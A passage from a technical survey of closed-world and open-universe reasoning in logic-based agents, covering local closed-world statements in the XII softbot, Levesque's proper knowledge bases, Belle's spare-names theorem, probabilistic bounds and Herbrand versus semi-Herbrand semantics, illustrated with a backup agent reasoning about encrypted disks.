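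This works only for changes the agent learns about. XII assumes that no hidden outside event makes its information false, which in practice means that the world changes more slowly than the agent plans and acts. If another user saves a file in /papers just after the listing, LCW(in(f, /papers)) is false and XII may report that it has printed everything. The softbot relaxes this assumption by attaching expiry times to its beliefs, including those about completeness, and by recovering from errors. This limits how long a stale listing can mislead it, but a file can still arrive before the listing expires.

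### What the method misses

*Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) presents the underlying inference method as tractable. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) describes the version that the Washington group published in 1997 as sound and tractable but incomplete. This version is fast because the local closed-world statements and the queries are restricted to conjunctions of positive atoms, so the program only has to match one conjunction against others. Even for such queries, it can miss conclusions that the agent's information supports. The agent then gets "unknown" and may look again unnecessarily, but it does not acquire a false belief.

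Doherty and colleagues' method is sound and complete, and still runs in polynomial time. It permits some uses of "or" and "not" in the statements and derives everything the 1997 method does. However, their semantics brings back domain closure and unique names as explicit axioms over a finite list of constants. This fits poorly with their example of an unmanned aircraft that keeps encountering new objects, since the list would need a constant for each car before the aircraft sees it. They also leave out updates, so their completeness result applies to a fixed state and does not cover the arrival of a new file.

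In *PSIPLAN*, Babaian and Schmolze (2000) identify another weakness, that a local closed-world (LCW) statement cannot have exceptions. Suppose the agent knows that a.ps is the only postscript file in /tex, but doesn't know which other files are there. It then moves into /tex a file called fig, whose format it doesn't know. It no longer knows all the postscript files in the directory, so it has to discard LCW(postscript(f) ∧ in(f, /tex)). It thereby loses the knowledge that no file other than a.ps and fig is a postscript file in /tex, although moving fig doesn't affect those other files.

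Their planner, PSIPLAN, stores the negative information directly and attaches the exceptions to it. In ordinary notation, the agent would keep

∀f (f ≠ a.ps ∧ f ≠ fig → ¬postscript(f) ∨ ¬in(f, /tex)).

Before the move, the agent knew that fig was not a postscript file or was not in /tex, but only because fig was in another directory. If it kept that disjunction and added in(fig, /tex), it would infer without evidence that fig is not a postscript file. PSIPLAN therefore deletes every disjunction that follows from "fig is not in /tex" before it records the new location. Babaian and Schmolze state as a theorem, without printing the proof, that their update procedure is correct and complete, meaning that the agent's new state of knowledge allows exactly the worlds that the action could have produced.

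In *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (2006), Babaian and Schmolze report that entailment in PSIPLAN is sound, complete and tractable even when the set of all objects is unknown or infinite. An agent can therefore have these guarantees without domain closure, though in a restricted language whose general statements are disjunctions of negated atoms with listed exceptions. PSIPLAN also treats exceptions as symbols, so it still assumes unique names. A file called b.ps counts as different from a.ps because the names differ.

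### Experiments with the softbot

An agent can also use local closed-world statements to decide when to stop searching. Golden and colleagues give the example of finding an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. If the airline has no such fare, and the agent knows that the airline's list of its own flights is complete, the agent has no reason to ask travel agents. Without that knowledge, it has to try every other source, and may contact the same travel agency several times through different telephone directories.

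XII therefore skips any observation that could only provide information it can already infer from its statements. It checks for such observations when it chooses actions, when it learns something new during planning and just before it runs a command.

To measure the savings, Golden and colleagues ran the softbot on two sets of Unix problems, with and without this reasoning. The goals were simple file searches, such as finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contains "theorem", and requests to move files. The softbot started each experiment with empty databases but kept what it had learned from one problem to the next. A problem timed out after 100 seconds of processor time.

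| Problem set | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | With LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

With LCW, the softbot either solved each problem or established that it had no solution. Without LCW, it ran out of time on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. In a typical file search without LCW, it also listed directories 16 times and checked its current directory 6 times when it already had the answer. The softbot held 155 LCW statements on average, and maintaining them added less than 15% to the computation for each plan examined.

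The savings probably came mostly from a few problems. If the totals count each timeout as 100 seconds, timeouts make up 800 of the 966 seconds in the first set and 100 of the 160 in the second. This fits Golden and colleagues' observation that, given an impossible goal, the softbot without LCW kept searching for something useful, while the softbot with LCW soon gave up. The comparison measures how much redundant looking the agent avoids, but not how often an outdated listing led it to a false conclusion about all the items.

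### Two paths to one file

On Unix, a hard link can give one file two path names. XII's description of the "ls" command treats a file as an object and its path as a property of that object, so XII's language can represent one file with two paths. Golden and colleagues do not discuss how the softbot would recognize that two directory entries refer to the same file.

If the agent doesn't recognize that /papers/a.tex and /drafts/b.tex are the same file, it gives them separate constants. It can still achieve the goal of printing every file in both directories, though it prints one file twice. But if the agent adds text to b.tex, it can end up with a false belief about a.tex. XII marks the length of b.tex as unknown, checks whether b.tex is in /papers, and concludes that it is not. It therefore keeps its statement that it knows the length of every file in /papers, even though the length it has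 recorded for a.tex is now wrong.

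## Infinitely many names, of which a few spare ones suffice (1998–2025)

The softbot needed a complete list before it could prove anything about all the files in a directory. In 1998, Hector Levesque instead supplied names in advance for every object that could ever turn up, rather than limiting the objects to those already named.

### Standard names

Levesque's language has infinitely many constants, called standard names, which all stand for different objects. If D1, D2, D3 and so on are standard names, the backup agent has a name for an unregistered disk before anybody mounts it, although it has no facts about that name.

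De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2011), in *Efficient Reasoning in Proper Knowledge Bases with Unknown Individuals*, write this assumption as a set of axioms, E, containing the usual rules for equality and an inequality for every pair of different standard names. Like Clark's equality theory, these axioms impose unique names but allow unnamed objects. With infinitely many names, however, unnamed objects do not affect what a finite set of sentences entails. Levesque proved that E combined with a finite set of sentences has a model exactly when it has a standard model, in which names and objects correspond one to one.

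To see why, take a model that contains unnamed objects. By a standard theorem of logic, we can assume that its objects can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sentences mention only finitely many names. Let the objects with those names keep them, and take all the other names away. Infinitely many objects now lack a name and infinitely many names are free, so we can hand the names out again, one to each object. The sentences stay true because they mention none of the names that moved. (An infinite set of premises could mention every name and leave none to hand out, so the theorem doesn't cover infinite sets.)

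Under this semantics the six facts entail the agent's goal, because D1 and D2 are different objects, but not the constraint, because D3 might be an unencrypted disk. Mounting D3 adds no name to the vocabulary, so the agent can't lose a conclusion merely because a name is new.

Reiter's axiom ∀x (x = D1 ∨ x = D2) is now contradictory, since the domain is always infinite. An agent with a complete list has to state that the list is complete separately for each predicate, for example as ∀x (disk(x) → x = D1 ∨ x = D2).

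### Proper knowledge bases

Levesque wanted to keep the speed of a database without requiring complete information. He defined a proper knowledge base as a finite set of sentences, consistent with E, of the forms

∀(e → P(x₁, …, xₙ)) and ∀(e → ¬P(x₁, …, xₙ)).

Here e is a condition built only from equations, "and", "or" and "not", and the initial ∀ covers all the variables. Each sentence stands for a possibly infinite set of positive or negative ground facts.

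Liu and Levesque (2003), in *A Tractability Result for Reasoning with Incomplete First-Order Knowledge Bases*, give the example of a robot security guard. The robot knows that Alice is alone in Room 1, that Bob and possibly others are in Room 2, and that Carol is not in the building. Part of what it knows about Room 1 is

∀x ∀y (x ≠ alice ∧ y = room1 → ¬in(x, y)),

which covers everybody except Alice, including people the robot has never met. The robot leaves the list for Room 2 open. If it considered only the three people it has names for, it would conclude that Bob is alone there, since Alice and Carol are both elsewhere.

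A proper knowledge base can't contain a disjunction of facts, or a general statement such as "every room has at most three occupants". Even with these restrictions, no algorithm can decide for every query whether a proper knowledge base entails it. If the knowledge base is empty, it entails the query only when the query is valid in first-order logic, and validity is undecidable.

### Evaluation with three values

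Levesque therefore proposed a procedure, V, that gives each query the value 1 (known to be true), 0 (known to be false) or ½ (unknown):

| Query | Value |
|---|---|
| Ground atom | 1 or 0 if a sentence in the knowledge base settles it, otherwise ½ |
| Equation between names | 1 if the names are identical, otherwise 0 |
| "not φ" | 1 minus the value of φ |
| "φ and ψ" | The smaller of the two values |
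| "φ or ψ" | The larger of the two values |
| "for all x, φ(x)" | The smallest value of φ over the names in the knowledge base and query, plus one new name |
| "there exists x such that φ(x)" | The largest value of φ over the same names |

For the backup agent's constraint, V tries D1, D2 and one new name, D3. The instances for D1 and D2 have the value 1. For D3, both disk(D3) and encrypted(D3) are unknown, so the instance has the value ½, and so does the constraint. Now suppose that a scan lets the agent add

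∀x (x ≠ D1 ∧ x ≠ D2 → ¬disk(x)).

The instance for D3 becomes true because D3 is not a disk, and V returns 1. For the goal of two distinct copies, V returns 1 in both cases.

One new name can represent infinitely many others because V gives the same value to the instance for each. Liu and Levesque prove that renaming constants consistently in both the knowledge base and the query leaves the value unchanged. Swapping D3 and D57 changes neither the agent's facts nor its constraint, so the instances for D3 and D57 must have the same value.

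Nested quantifiers can require more names. Once V has substituted D3 for one variable, D3 counts as a name in the query, so the next quantifier also tries D4. If the agent knows only that everything except D1 is offline, V can therefore confirm that at least five, or at least fifty, objects are offline.

Liu and Levesque also show how to run V on database tables. For each predicate and each negated predicate, they store the known instances, or the exceptions if it applies to everything else. The running time is at most proportional to l · w · nᵍ, where l is the length of the query and n is the size of the relevant part of the knowledge base. The exponent g is the number of atoms or equations that jointly guard the variables in the query, and w is the size of the largest condition that is neither a list of names nor the complement of one. Apart from the factor w, this is the bound for an ordinary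 database.

### Queries for which V is complete

V is sound, so its answers 1 and 0 are always correct. But like the earlier three-valued treatments of nulls, it can return ½ even when the knowledge base entails an answer. For example, it returns ½ for "D3 is encrypted or D3 is not encrypted" when encrypted(D3) is unknown.

Levesque proved that V is complete for queries in a normal form called NF. As Liu and Lakemeyer (2008) explain in *On the Expressiveness of Levesque's Normal Form*, NF excludes queries that contain a logical puzzle. Its definition uses logical separability. A set of sentences is logically separable if every consistent set of ground facts, positive or negative, that rules out the whole set also rules out at least one of its members. The pair "D3 is encrypted" and "D3 is not encrypted" is not separable, because the two sentences contradict each other even without any facts,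 while neither is ruled out on its own. NF contains all ground atoms and equations, and is closed under negation. It allows a conjunction only when its parts are logically separable, and a "for all" only when its instances are.

A simpler test covers many practical queries. If no predicate occurs both with and without negation, the query is in NF. All positive queries pass this test, as does the agent's constraint, which is equivalent to ∀x (¬disk(x) ∨ encrypted(x)). When V returns "unknown" for the constraint, the agent's facts entail neither the constraint nor its negation.

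Levesque conjectured that every first-order query has an equivalent in NF. Liu and Lakemeyer disproved this with the sentence that a relation is transitive. Take the relation from(x, y), meaning that file x comes from file y, and suppose the agent knows

from(f1, f2), from(f2, f3), from(f3, f4), ¬from(f1, f4).

The relation can't be transitive, because f1 would then come from f4. But V checks only three files at a time, and every set of three leaves some relevant fact unknown, so it returns ½. Extending the query with a version of the rule for four-file chains would fix this case, but a five-file chain would cause the same problem. Transitivity entails such a rule for every length of chain, and none of these rules follows from a shorter clause that transitivity also entails. Liu and Lakemeyer prove that a sentence in NF can have such irreducible consequences only up to some fixed length,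 so no sentence in NF is equivalent to transitivity.

### Disjunctive knowledge

In 2002, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque extended proper knowledge bases to include disjunctions. A proper⁺ knowledge base consists of sentences ∀(e → c), where c is a clause instead of a single atom or negated atom. The agent can now record that D1 or D2 is encrypted, or use a rule such as "if x is mounted, x is encrypted".

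Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2004), in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, distinguish two uses of disjunction: applying a rule to known facts, which takes little computation, and working through all the cases that a disjunction leaves open, which can take a great deal. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's earlier procedure, the form of the query determined how many disjunctions to split into cases. The 2004 version takes that number as a separate setting.

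Both procedures ground the clauses over the names in the knowledge base and query, plus as many new names as there are variables in the largest clause. They then use unit propagation, which removes an alternative from a disjunction when its opposite is known.

In one example, everybody is compatible with Ann or Bob, compatibility is mutual, and Bob and Fred are not compatible. Unit propagation alone shows that Fred is compatible with Ann. To show that everybody is compatible with somebody, the procedure must split one disjunction, "x is compatible with Ann or with Bob", because the answer may differ between the two cases. Liu and colleagues also construct a puzzle from just eight disjunctions with three alternatives each, for which the procedure needs eight levels of splitting.

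For knowledge bases without variables, the running time with at most s levels of splitting is proportional to (l · n)ˢ⁺¹, where l is the size of the query and n is the size of the knowledge base. The procedure is always sound, but for a fixed s it can miss conclusions.

### Belle's spare-names theorem

If the query is a ground formula, an ordinary propositional solver can find the exact answer. Belle (2017) proves this in *Open-Universe Weighted Model Counting*. The theorem has three conditions:

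1. The knowledge base Δ is a finite, non-empty set of sentences ∀(e → c), where c is a clause without equations.
2. Each condition e is built from equations of the form x = a, between a variable and a name.
3. No sentence in Δ has more than k variables. (Belle calls the largest number of variables in a sentence the rank of Δ.)

Let α be a ground formula. If we ground Δ over all the names in Δ and α, plus k new names, and add ¬α, we get a finite set of propositional formulas. Then Δ entails α exactly when this set has no model.

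Belle shows with an example why the mentioned names are not enough. Let Δ be:

- ∀x (x ≠ jane → smoker(x))
- ∀x ∀y friends(x, y)
- ∀x ∀y (smoker(x) ∧ friends(x, y) → smoker(y))

Does Jane smoke? Everybody else does, everybody is friends with everybody, and friends of smokers smoke. So she does.

The only name in Δ and the query is jane. If a program grounds over this name alone, the first sentence has no instance, because jane ≠ jane is false. The second yields friends(jane, jane), and the third yields only that if Jane smokes, Jane smokes. These formulas are consistent with ¬smoker(jane), so the program wrongly reports that Δ does not entail smoker(jane).

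Since k is 2, the theorem calls for two new names, say john and bob. The grounding now includes smoker(john), friends(john, jane) and

smoker(john) ∧ friends(john, jane) → smoker(jane).

Together with ¬smoker(jane), these are contradictory, so the program gives the right answer.

In this example the program misses a valid conclusion, whereas grounding the agent's constraint over the known disks produced an invalid one. Here "for all" occurs in a premise, and leaving out instances weakens it. In the agent's case it occurred in a query, which becomes easier to satisfy when instances are left out.

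The spare names add little computation. With 100 mentioned names and k = 2, a sentence with two variables has 100² = 10,000 instances over the mentioned names and 102² = 10,404 with the spare ones, an increase of about 4%. With k = 3, the number rises from 1,000,000 to 1,092,727, or about 9%. In Belle's tests on the Jane example, the average running time rose from 0.175 to 0.182 seconds.

### Why unmentioned names are interchangeable

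One direction of the theorem is immediate. If Δ does not entail α, some interpretation over all the names makes Δ true and α false. This interpretation also satisfies the finite grounding, because the grounding contains only instances of Δ, so the grounding does not entail α either.

For the other direction, suppose that the finite grounding and ¬α have a model M. We can extend M to all the names by choosing a spare name, s, and treating every unmentioned name as a copy of it. An atom then has the truth value that M gives it after each unmentioned name is replaced with s. For example, friends(dave, jane) is true if friends(s, jane) is true in M.

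If an instance of a sentence ∀(e → c) has a true condition e, the condition stays true when s replaces the instance's unmentioned names. This is because e only compares variables with mentioned names, and neither s nor any name it replaces is mentioned. The new instance therefore belongs to the finite grounding, so its clause is true in M. By construction, the original clause has the same truth value, so Δ is true over all the names. α remains false because it contains only mentioned names, so Δ does not entail α.

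This argument uses only one spare name, however many variables the sentences have. Belle's proof instead swaps the unmentioned names in each ground clause for spare ones, and k spare names are always enough for the swap. But if two clauses share an atom, separate swaps could give that atom two different truth values. Copying a single name avoids this problem.

(Drabent's program p(x, x) needed two spare constants because its query had two variables. In Belle's theorem, the query is ground and brings its own names.)

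### What the theorem excludes

The theorem does not allow equations between variables, and the copying argument shows why. Suppose a badly written policy requires that, of any two different disks, exactly one is the primary:

- ∀x ∀y (x ≠ y → primary(x) ∨ primary(y))
- ∀x ∀y (x ≠ y → ¬primary(x) ∨ ¬primary(y))

For simplicity, everything in the domain is a disk. With two names, the policy is satisfiable because D1 can be the primary while D2 is not. With three names, it is contradictory because two of the disks must have the same status. Grounding over k = 2 spare names therefore misses the contradiction. Copying fails because the condition x ≠ y applies to D2 and its copy, but not to D2 and itself.

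This exclusion matters in practice because "at most one" also requires comparing variables. For instance, the agent can't state that each disk has at most one serial number.

The theorem also excludes "there exists" from the knowledge base, so the agent can't record that some unidentified disk is unencrypted. Queries have to be ground, but Levesque's results partly offset this restriction, because a finite knowledge base entails ∀x φ(x) exactly when it entails φ(n) for every name n that occurs in the knowledge base or the query, and for one name that occurs in neither. The agent can therefore check its constraint with three ground queries, about D1, D2 and D3.

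Finally, the theorem excludes function symbols such as copy_of. *On Progression and Query Evaluation in First-Order Knowledge Bases with Function Symbols* (Belle and Lakemeyer 2011) had extended proper⁺ knowledge bases to functions and given a sound and complete decision procedure for certain kinds of queries.

### Names for unknown individuals

Two different standard names can't refer to the same object, so an agent needs another kind of constant for an object it has not identified. De Giacomo and colleagues add null values like Reiter's to proper knowledge bases, and the axioms in E contain no inequalities for these null values.

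This solves a problem that Reiter's method could not: whether a copy of the payroll data on D1 and D2 survives when disk E fails. De Giacomo and colleagues replace the null value E with each standard name in the knowledge base and query, and with one new name, and run V each time:

| E is | A surviving copy |
|---|---|
| D1 | On D2 |
| D2 | On D1 |
| Another object, D3 | On D1 and on D2 |

V returns 1 in all three cases, so the answer is "yes". If the agent asks whether D1 has failed, V returns 1 in the first case and ½ in the other two, so the answer is "unknown".

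Replacements can contradict the knowledge base. If the agent also knows that nothing except D1 and D2 has failed, E can't be D3. The procedure has to discard this case so that the agent can conclude that E is D1 or D2. To save time, De Giacomo and colleagues work out the impossible replacements before any query arrives and store them in a table. The agent can add partial information about identity, such as "E is D1 or D5" or "E and F are different", by ruling out further replacements.

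The method is sound for all queries and complete for those in NF, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of null values. With 100 standard names, one null value gives 101 cases and three give 101 × 102 × 103 = 1,061,106, because each additional null value may need another new name. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the method is efficient only if the number of null values grows no faster than the logarithm of the knowledge base's size.

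They also leave out unknown objects that depend on other objects, such as "the controller of D1". Naming these would require function symbols, and with unrestricted function symbols it is undecidable whether E entails a formula, even one whose only predicate is equality.

### Probabilities over unknown objects

Belle designed the spare-names theorem for computing probabilities. In weighted model counting, each model of a propositional theory has a weight, and the probability of a query is the total weight of the models in which it is true divided by the total weight of all models. Belle applies this method to the grounding with k spare names. A query the knowledge base entails then has probability 1, and a query it contradicts has probability 0.

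Between these extremes, the result can depend on the number of spare names. Suppose the agent knows only

∀x (encrypted(x) ∨ alarm(D1)),

and all models have equal weight. With D1 and one spare name, there are five models. The alarm is on in four of them, so its probability is 4/5. A second spare name would change this to 8/9, and further names would bring it closer to 1. Belle fixes the number of spare names at k, which makes the probability well defined, but notes that other definitions are possible.

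Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, compute bounds that hold for every probability distribution consistent with the knowledge base, without choosing one. They treat each ground atom as a numerical variable p, and the equation p² = p restricts it to 0 or 1. The product p · q represents "p and q". A knowledge base can contain polynomial equations and inequalities between these variables, and bounds on their expected values.

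In their main example, if x and y are rivals for the love of z, the probability of war between x and y is at least 75%. Everybody except Antony and Cleopatra is certainly Antony's rival for Cleopatra. So the probability of war between Antony and Octavian is at least 75%, even though the knowledge base doesn't mention Octavian. The same holds for anybody else it doesn't mention.

To prove a bound, the method assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction called a sum-of-squares refutation. The square of a real number is never negative, so the expected value of a square isn't either. A refutation combines squares with the given constraints into an expression that equals −1, even though its expected value can't be negative.

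The contradictory policy about primary disks has a simple refutation. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be 1 or 0 depending on whether D1, D2 and D3 are primary. The policy requires

p₁ + p₂ = 1, p₁ + p₃ = 1, p₂ + p₃ = 1.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2p₁ = 1, so (2p₁ − 1)² must be 0. But expanding the square gives 4p₁² − 4p₁ + 1, which is 1 because p₁² = p₁. This argument has degree 2, since it multiplies at most two variables together.

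Ge and colleagues limit the degree to d and the number of variables in each sentence to k. They ground the knowledge base over its constants and k spare names, and use a single unknown for all products that differ only in their spare names. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method, can then search for a refutation of degree d. For fixed d and k, the running time is polynomial in the numbers of constants, sentences and predicates per sentence. For weighted model counting, by comparison, researchers know fast algorithms only for various classes of sentences with two variables. They believe that the problem is intractable for some sentences with three variables, which is the number in the rule about rivals.

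A polynomial-time computation can still take a long time. One two-place predicate, 100 constants and two spare names give 10,404 ground atoms and about 54 million products of degree at most 2. Merging products that differ only in their spare names can at best halve this number.

Ge and colleagues also state that whenever a degree-d refutation exists over all the names, one also exists over the constants and k spare names. But their language allows conditions such as x ≠ y, which makes the policy about primary disks a counterexample. It has k = 2 and a genuine model over two names, so no refutation exists over them, although the refutation above works over three.

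Their proof starts from a solution for k names and averages it over all permutations of them. For the policy, each disk is then primary with probability ½, and two disks are never both primary. The proof extends these values to all the other names and checks each constraint separately, and each one holds. But squares can involve more than k names at once. With three disks, the expected value of (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 3/2)² would be −3/4, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative.

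The claim does hold if conditions compare variables only with constants, as in the example about Antony. The copying argument then works because a square is still a square after s replaces all the unmentioned names. With conditions such as x ≠ y, any refutation found is still valid, but the method may miss some, and its bounds may be looser than necessary.

The method has two further inherent limits. Nobody knows in advance which degree a problem needs, and for some problems the degree grows with the number of variables, which makes the running time exponential. The method also can't express that two events are independent. If D1 and D2 each fail with probability 10%, independent failures would destroy both copies with probability 1%. Without the assumption of independence, the best upper bound is 10%, the same as for one disk with two labels.

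## Which inferences need which assumption (2006–2019)

Belle's theorem covers ground queries to a restricted kind of knowledge base. A more general test looks only at the form of the premises and the conclusion, and shows whether an argument depends on domain closure, unique names, both or neither. It comes from work that studies Herbrand semantics as a logic in its own right. Hinrichs and Genesereth took this up in 2006 because the logic programming literature had results only for cases where Herbrand semantics and ordinary logic agree. (They then discovered that researchers on inductive theorem proving already knew what they had proved.)

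### Conclusions that need neither assumption

A sentence is universal if all its quantifiers stand at the front and are "for all", and existential if they all stand at the front and are "there exists". Sentences without quantifiers count as both. Hinrichs and Genesereth prove that if the premises are universal, the conclusion is existential and none of them contains equality, the conclusion follows from the premises under Herbrand semantics exactly when it does in ordinary logic.

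If ordinary logic entails ∃x ψ(x), then Herbrand semantics does too, because every Herbrand model is also an ordinary model. For the converse, suppose that ordinary logic does not entail ∃x ψ(x).

1. Some structure then makes the premises true and ∃x ψ(x) false.
2. In that structure, ∀x ¬ψ(x) is true, so the premises and ∀x ¬ψ(x) together have a model.
3. All these sentences are universal, so by Herbrand's theorem they also have a Herbrand model.
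4. In the Herbrand model, the premises are true and ∃x ψ(x) is false, so Herbrand semantics does not entail the conclusion either.

The third step would fail for a universal conclusion, whose negation is existential and therefore outside Herbrand's theorem.

The backup agent's six facts have no quantifiers, so they qualify as premises. They entail that some encrypted disk holds a copy:

∃x (disk(x) ∧ encrypted(x) ∧ holds_copy(x)).

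This conclusion is safe even if the rack holds unregistered disks or one disk has two labels. The agent's existential conclusions would still be safe if it added universal rules, such as "every mounted disk is encrypted". These conclusions may also contain "not", as long as the premises establish the negative facts.

Premises can entail an existential statement without entailing any particular instance of it. For example, the log entry encrypted(D1) ∨ encrypted(D2) entails that something is encrypted, but not which disk. *Herbrand's Theorem* (2025) gives a model-theoretic proof that there is always a finite list of ground instances such that at least one is true in each model. In this example, the list is encrypted(D1), encrypted(D2).

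The theorem also implies that adding a new name doesn't affect Herbrand entailment for these premises and conclusions, because entailment in ordinary logic doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Mounting D3 therefore cannot invalidate the conclusion that some encrypted disk holds a copy.

This guarantee does not extend to existential premises. For example, p(a) and ∃x ¬p(x) have no Herbrand model when a is the only constant, but they have one once b is added to the vocabulary. The backup agent would face the same problem if an audit reported that some disk is unencrypted. With only D1 and D2 in the vocabulary, this report contradicts the six facts. Contradictory premises entail everything, so the agent could conclude that no disk holds a copy. Adding the name D3 removes the contradiction.

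In their talk on *Reasoning Inside The Box*, Cohen and Zohar (2017) list "non-monotone" among the drawbacks of Herbrand logic. The logic is non-monotone when the premises determine the vocabulary, because a new premise can then introduce a new name. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* restricts the domain to named individuals for its counts. It notes, however, that this restriction preserves satisfiability if the domain is large enough and the logic is one in which every satisfiable set of axioms has a finite model.

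### Three conclusions about an elevator

The agent's constraint, that every disk is encrypted, is a universal conclusion, so the theorem doesn't apply. Horbach and Weidenbach (2008), in *Superposition for Fixed Domains*, show what such conclusions need with a building that has three floors and two elevators, a and b. They consider three claims:

- **Anyone who boards a or b on the ground floor can reach the restaurant.** This follows in ordinary logic.
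- **Anyone who boards any elevator on the ground floor can reach the restaurant.** This needs domain closure, because the managers might have a private elevator that skips the restaurant floor.
- **Elevator b never reaches the company floor.** Domain closure is not enough here, because the rules don't exclude additional trips by elevator b. The claim holds only in the minimal model, where nothing happens unless the rules require it.

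The agent's constraint resembles the second claim. The six facts already determine whether D1 and D2 are encrypted, so the agent does not need a closed-world assumption, but it does need to rule out other disks.

### Structures that allow aliases but no unnamed objects

Herbrand semantics assumes both domain closure and unique names. *Towards Automated Reasoning in Herbrand Structures* (Cohen, Rowe and Zohar, 2019) separates the two assumptions by distinguishing semi-Herbrand structures, in which every object has at least one name, from Herbrand structures, in which every object has exactly one.

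(Terminology varies. Horbach and Weidenbach's "Herbrand interpretations" let several terms denote the same object, so they are semi-Herbrand structures in this sense.)

Cohen and colleagues prove that without equality, Herbrand and semi-Herbrand structures give the same consequences, whatever quantifiers the sentences contain. For any semi-Herbrand structure M, there is a Herbrand structure H in which each ground atom has the same truth value as in M. Every combination of ground atoms with "and", "or" and "not" then also has the same truth value in both structures. The same holds for sentences with "for all" and "there exists", because every object in M is named by a ground term, so checking every object amounts to checking every ground term.

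This construction splits a disk with two labels into two identical disks. In the proof of Herbrand's theorem, it worked only for universal sentences, because H could omit an unnamed object that made an existential sentence true. This problem does not arise for a semi-Herbrand structure, which has no unnamed objects.

This is why the agent's constraint, which contains no equality, needed Reiter's domain closure axiom but no inequality between D1 and D2.

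Herbrand and semi-Herbrand semantics give different consequences when the language has equality and at least two ground terms. For example, D1 ≠ D2 is true in every Herbrand structure but false in a semi-Herbrand structure where both names denote the same disk. Adding Clark's first two schemas as premises removes the difference, because they make any two different ground terms denote different objects.

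Cohen and colleagues print a weaker version of the second schema, which compares only terms that differ in exactly one argument. This makes no difference for a one-place function symbol such as copy_of. But suppose array(x, y) names the storage array built from disks x and y. The terms array(D1, D2) and array(D2, D1) differ in both arguments, so the printed axioms allow them to denote the same array, while Clark's version rules this out.

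Clark's schemas also extend the theorem about existential conclusions to those that contain equality or inequality. Suppose we treat "=" as an ordinary predicate and add the two schemas and x = x to the premises. Under Herbrand semantics, "=" then holds only between identical terms. The added axioms are all universal, so the theorem still applies. Such a conclusion therefore follows from universal premises under Herbrand semantics exactly when it follows in ordinary logic from those premises and unique names, without domain closure.

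The agent's goal of two distinct copies is a conclusion of this kind. For the six facts, the four possible combinations give these results:

| Conclusion | Neither assumption | Unique names only | Domain closure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some encrypted disk holds a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two distinct disks hold a copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every disk is encrypted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
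| There are exactly two disks | No | No | No | Yes |

### Inequality without an equality sign

It would be a mistake to infer that a program is safe from aliases if its rules never mention equality. Suppose D1 and D2 are two labels for one encrypted disk, but the agent has recorded only encrypted(D1). Negation as failure then yields ¬encrypted(D2). The sentences

encrypted(D1), ¬encrypted(D2)

contain no equality sign, but both can be true only if D1 and D2 are different disks. If the agent wipes unencrypted disks before encrypting them, it will erase the disk it knows as D1.

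Cohen and colleagues' result doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees the same conclusions from the same premises, and negation as failure adds a premise, which is false here. According to Hinrichs and Genesereth, the rule is safe for a sentence φ only when the other premises already entail φ or its negation. Here they entail neither encrypted(D2) nor ¬encrypted(D2).

One remedy is a completion axiom, ∀x (encrypted(x) → x = D1), which implies that D2 is not encrypted only if D1 ≠ D2 is added. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* proves that, for databases of ground facts and their disjunctions, the models of a theory with such axioms are the stable models of a corresponding program, whichever inequalities the user includes.

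Rules with an explicit inequality have the same weakness. *The Logic of Logic Programming* (Denecker and Warren, 2023) discusses a common homework exercise in which two people are siblings if they are different and share a parent. The facts list Tessa and Jonah as children of David. If the student also enters "tess" as a child of David, the program derives that Tess and Tessa are siblings, even if they are the same person.

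Denecker and Warren split a program into definitions and a "Herbrand axiom". The definitions, such as the one for siblings, make no assumption about names. The axiom imposes domain closure and unique names for a chosen set of symbols. In a structure where "tess" and "tessa" denote the same person, the definition alone does not make that person her own sibling.

The choice of symbols matters because some terms are data structures. A program that searches the list [1, 2, 3] relies on that list being different from [4, 5]. Without unique names, the rules for list membership have a model with only one object. Every number and every list denotes that object, so the lists store no information. For multiplication, by contrast, 2 × 3 and 6 should denote the same number, so Denecker and Warren leave × out of the set. A programmer could leave out disk labels too, because the program builds its own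 lists but does not determine which label belongs to which disk.

### What an algorithm can decide

Domain closure makes reasoning easier when a finite vocabulary has no function symbols. Such a vocabulary has finitely many ground atoms, so Hinrichs and Genesereth ground the sentences and replace each atom with a propositional symbol. Herbrand entailment then becomes propositional entailment, which an algorithm can decide. In ordinary logic, entailment is undecidable even without function symbols if the vocabulary has a two-place predicate.

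With function symbols, Herbrand entailment becomes harder to decide than ordinary entailment. Ordinary entailment is semi-decidable, meaning an algorithm can eventually confirm every conclusion that follows but may run forever on one that doesn't. Hinrichs and Genesereth show that Herbrand entailment is not even semi-decidable.

The proof uses the problem of whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. A computer can find a solution, if one exists, by trying all the numbers in turn, but no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists. A few universal axioms, using a constant 0 and a successor function s, define addition and multiplication over the numerals 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on.

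"This equation has a solution" is then an existential conclusion, and an algorithm can confirm it whenever it is true. "This equation has no solution" is universal, and Herbrand semantics entails it exactly when it is true. No algorithm can confirm every true conclusion of this second kind. If one could, running it alongside the search for a solution would decide any such equation, because one of the two would eventually stop, but no algorithm can decide all such equations.

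No proof system with finite, checkable proofs can derive everything that Herbrand semantics entails. Genesereth and Kao reply that nothing is lost, because every conclusion of ordinary logic is still provable and the conclusions that Herbrand semantics adds are a bonus. They also point out that a prover for ordinary logic may run forever when a conclusion doesn't follow. They are right about provability, but the added conclusions are only as reliable as the assumption that every object has a name.

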